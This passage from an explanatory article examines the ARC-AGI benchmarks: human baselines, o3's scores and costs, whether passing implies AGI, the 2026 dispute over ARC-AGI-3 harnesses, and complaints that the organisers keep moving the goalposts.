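*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found the same unreliability with ordinary ARC-style questions. The researchers generated 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids, and tested models that anyone can download. The best model solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. However, the models' internal representations were similar for tasks that call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the puzzles looked quite different. This suggests that the models form some real abstractions, although the researchers have not shown that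 the models use them to find answers.

### Whether scores predict other abilities

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on the original ConceptARC and on the new tasks, although the average score fell from 54% to 31%. So a model's score on one set of ARC-like puzzles helps predict how it will rank on another. There is much less evidence that it predicts abilities beyond grid puzzles.

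Some very small networks count against a general link between higher ARC scores and progress toward AGI. Vahdati and colleagues list one with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and one with only 76,000 that scores between 20% and 34%. The developer of the 67-cent system objects that the 7 million figure leaves out more than 100 million other parameters that the network trains. Still, both networks match or beat the best contest entry of 2020, and neither can hold a conversation or write a computer program.

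The link between ARC scores and progress toward AGI may be closer among general-purpose language models, since larger models tend to score higher. Vahdati and colleagues could not tell whether this comes from better reasoning or from training on ARC-like material. Greenblatt expected work on raising ARC scores to transfer poorly to more important tasks, and preferred to test AI directly on the work of research scientists and engineers. Chollet had similarly proposed in 2019 checking whether systems that did well on ARC were also useful at real tasks, but none of these studies did so.

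## Does passing the test mean AGI has arrived?

People can mean three different things when they treat a pass on ARC-AGI as news about AGI:

- A pass is sufficient: any system that passes is AGI.
- A pass is necessary: a real AGI would pass, so a system that fails is not one.
- A pass is a milestone: the system has gained something AGI needs, but may still lack other things.

The organisers reject the claim that passing the test means AGI has arrived. When AI scored badly, they relied on the claim that an AGI must be able to pass, and when it scored well, on the claim that passing isn't enough. Those two claims are compatible. All three depend on what counts as passing, which for the original benchmark was the prize's target of 85%.

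### Which people the 85% line represents

The organisers had taken 85% from an average on the easier training tasks. LeGris and colleagues at New York University published much better evidence of human performance in *H-ARC* (2024). They tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public tasks, allowing three attempts at each test grid. On average, the workers solved about 76% of the training tasks but only about 64% of the evaluation tasks, though 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one worker. Some sources give 77% for the evaluation tasks, but that is much closer to the study's average for the training tasks.

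The organisers preferred to cite their two testers, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and, according to ARC Prize, solved every task between them. "Human level" on the original benchmark could therefore be roughly 64%, 98% or 100%, depending on whether it means a typical online worker, a capable and motivated person, or a group in which somebody solves each puzzle. The 85% threshold matches none of these. A program that scores 75% probably does better than the typical online worker, while one that scores 90% still fails puzzles that a careful person can solve.

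The 85% threshold is also imprecise because the test has only 100 hidden tasks. A program that would solve 85% of such puzzles on average could easily score 80% or 90% on a particular set.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers stopped using an average and kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, out of between two and ten who tried each one. This shows that people can do the tasks without training, which is what the organisers wanted to know, but not that a typical person can do all of them.

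### The o3 result

A program first crossed the 85% line in December 2024. OpenAI's o3 was a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on the 100 semi-private tasks at two settings that OpenAI chose:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
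| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are based on the price OpenAI later set for o3-pro, a related model. The organisers paid people about $5 a task. The higher setting used roughly 172 times as much computing power as the lower one and scored about 12 points more.

Neither run could win the grand prize, because OpenAI's model was closed and ran on the company's own servers. The cheaper run stayed within the separate public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and took first place there, but it scored nine points below the 85% target. The other run passed 85% but cost far more than the limit.

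OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles. This was fair, since Chollet had published those tasks for training. But the organisers had not tested a version without this training, so they could not say how much it had helped. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different and did worse on these puzzles. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium on ARC-AGI-1, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

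Chollet still considered the December result a breakthrough. He thought the older GPT models could not have reached o3's scores even with more computing power. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each a kind of program written in ordinary language, and used another model to judge which were promising. In his view, this let o3 make new combinations of what it had learned, which earlier language models could not do.

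Chollet wrote that the benchmark "is not an acid test for AGI" and that he didn't think o3 was AGI. Even at the higher compute setting, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find straightforward. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would still get over 95% without training.

Chollet's announcement mentions, for another reason, a result that is a stronger argument against treating a pass as sufficient. By then, a large combination of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private tasks, four points short of the prize target. People had built these programs to solve grid puzzles, and if adding a few more had closed the gap, nobody would have called the result a general intelligence.

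Pfister and Jud made a related case in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle states that o3 is not AGI. They argued that ARC puzzles are a very specific kind of problem, which a system can solve by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations and checking each attempt against the demonstrations before it answers. Most problems in the physical world and in human affairs come with neither a way to check attempts in advance nor a list of operations to combine. Pfister and Jud concluded that o3's approach could not be a basis for AGI, and proposed testing systems on a much wider variety of unfamiliar tasks.

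Their point about the puzzles is convincing, but their account of o3 is less well supported. OpenAI had not published how the model worked, and Chollet described his own similar explanation as speculation. Even if o3's method needs a way to check its answers, that doesn't prove it can't lead to AGI, because a more capable system might learn to find or build its own checks. Their argument does show that a high ARC score alone can't establish that AGI has arrived.

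### What the organisers had said before o3

Chollet wrote that he and his colleagues had said "dozens of times" that year that the benchmark was not an acid test for AGI. Kamradt had made a similar point in October. In early December, two weeks before the o3 result, ARC Prize described the contest as an experiment to find out whether AGI needs new ideas, which is a much more modest purpose than detecting AGI.

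Chollet had sounded less firm in June, however. In the launch-day podcast, Patel asked him whether a model that reached about 80% within a year would be AGI. Chollet thought that quite possible, but said he would want the model not to have been trained on material designed to anticipate the test. OpenAI's use of the training tasks arguably broke this condition, so he could reject o3 without contradicting himself. But a listener could reasonably have concluded that a model that passed without such training might well be AGI.

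The organisers' publicity encouraged the same impression by calling ARC-AGI the "only formal benchmark of AGI". That December, TechCrunch reported that Chollet and Knoop had been criticised for overselling the benchmark as a measure of progress toward AGI while people still disagreed about what AGI was.

The criticism seems fair as a complaint about emphasis. The organisers did not promise that passing the test would prove AGI had arrived, and in places they said it would not. But they put AGI in the name and the headlines, and left that qualification to blog posts and interviews.

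### A criterion that no single test can meet

In the o3 announcement, Chollet also wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI.

This avoids the main weakness of a fixed benchmark, which is that developers can prepare for a known type of puzzle. Nobody can prepare for every task that somebody might invent later. It also explains why the organisers keep making new tests. They are looking for remaining gaps, and one good example is enough to show that a gap exists.

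The criterion is much better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it. If designers can't find a task that people can do and AI can't, there may be no such task, or they may not have thought of it, so someone would have to decide how long to keep looking. The criterion is also very demanding, because a system that did nearly all paid work better than people but was hopeless at one odd kind of children's game would not qualify. Anyone who defines AGI by economic value would find that absurd, while Chollet would say the game showed that there was something the system couldn't learn.

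The foundation applied this reasoning to ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The benchmark consists of turn-based games on a grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. Players have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply what they learned to harder levels. ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that humans scored 100% and the best AI 0.26%. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation released data from 458 people who had played the games and presented the data as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI."

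That sentence treats passing as necessary for AGI. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Chollet's reasoning that ordinary people can solve the games, so a true AGI would too. This follows from the foundation's definition of AGI, but it works only if a low score means that the system can't learn the games. Within a few months, OpenAI had shown that a low score might not mean that.

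### The dispute over the harness

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. OpenAI found this strange because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connected the model to the games.

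After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

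Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any customer could use, if the developer reported them along with the cost. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even.

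A harness of the kind he ruled out can raise scores greatly. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan their moves. Two Claude models together reached about 99% on the public games, without any change to the models. The researchers ran the weaker model first, reran its poor games with the stronger one, and kept the higher score. Designers can also study the public games in advance, so this is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games. But it suggests that existing models already had much of the necessary ability.

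The foundation now reports two scores. One comes from its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The other comes from a "provider adapter", which uses a company's own settings to preserve the model's reasoning between moves. The September row below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December rows come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on that year's results (Faisal, 2026).

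| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |

The choice of harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which had appeared in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the models had improved.

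Whether an AI has "passed" ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on whether one uses its score with the standard harness or with the adapter. The foundation holds that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness. This view has some merit, since a very capable learner ought to be able to write itself adequate notes. But the people in the study remembered their earlier thoughts while they played, and the adapter gives a model something similar, so it seems fairer for comparing models with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing one company's model with another's.

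The human side of the comparison is also ambiguous, much as it was in 2024. The benchmark compares the number of moves an AI needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. If this is about right, GPT-6 Astra had overtaken the average tester even in the standard harness. The foundation reported that Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels.

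Efficiency can be measured by cost as well as by moves, though. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the foundation estimated that the electricity equivalent to what a person's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. The foundation's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a human does, and whether Astra does so depends on which measure is used.

### Moving the goalposts

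OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. The foundation called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

Meanwhile, programs had also passed ARC-AGI-2. The best contest entry scored 24% in 2025, but in December 2026 four teams passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen's program at 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that it won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Unlike o3, these programs ran offline, and their code is public. They are good evidence that people have learned to solve such puzzles cheaply, but poor evidence of AGI. Faisal also reports that a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored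 about 36% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

AI has scored highly on three benchmarks with AGI in their names, and each time the organisers have said that AGI has not arrived. People understandably complain that the organisers keep moving the goalposts.

The dates suggest that the organisers did not present a pass as proof of AGI and later change their position. They had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, long before any program came close to 85% on the original. Chollet published his criterion on the same day as the o3 result, before either successor was public. The foundation also says it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

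The complaint applies more strongly to the way they present low scores. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Kamradt, now the foundation's president, said that one way to prove AI isn't yet as smart as people is to build a very tricky collection of puzzle games. Since the designers look for tasks that current AI fails, a low score at launch is close to guaranteed. It shows that such tasks still exist, which is all that Chollet's criterion requires, but not how far away AGI is. Within six months of the "0.26%" of March 2026, which had looked like an immense gap, a model reached 62.7% in the standard harness and nearly 100% with the adapter. The original benchmark had lasted five years before a model passed 85%.

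The next benchmark could make the complaint harder to answer. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. The foundation has also said it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. These abilities are important, but regular people may not have them to any great degree. Most people have never had an important new idea in mathematics, yet the organisers link the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests to the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

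If untrained people can do the new tasks easily and AI can't, ARC-AGI-4 will fit the 2024 criterion as well as its predecessors did. But if the tasks need unusual talent, an AI that fails them might still match an ordinary person at everything. The foundation would then be asking for more than its own definition of AGI requires.
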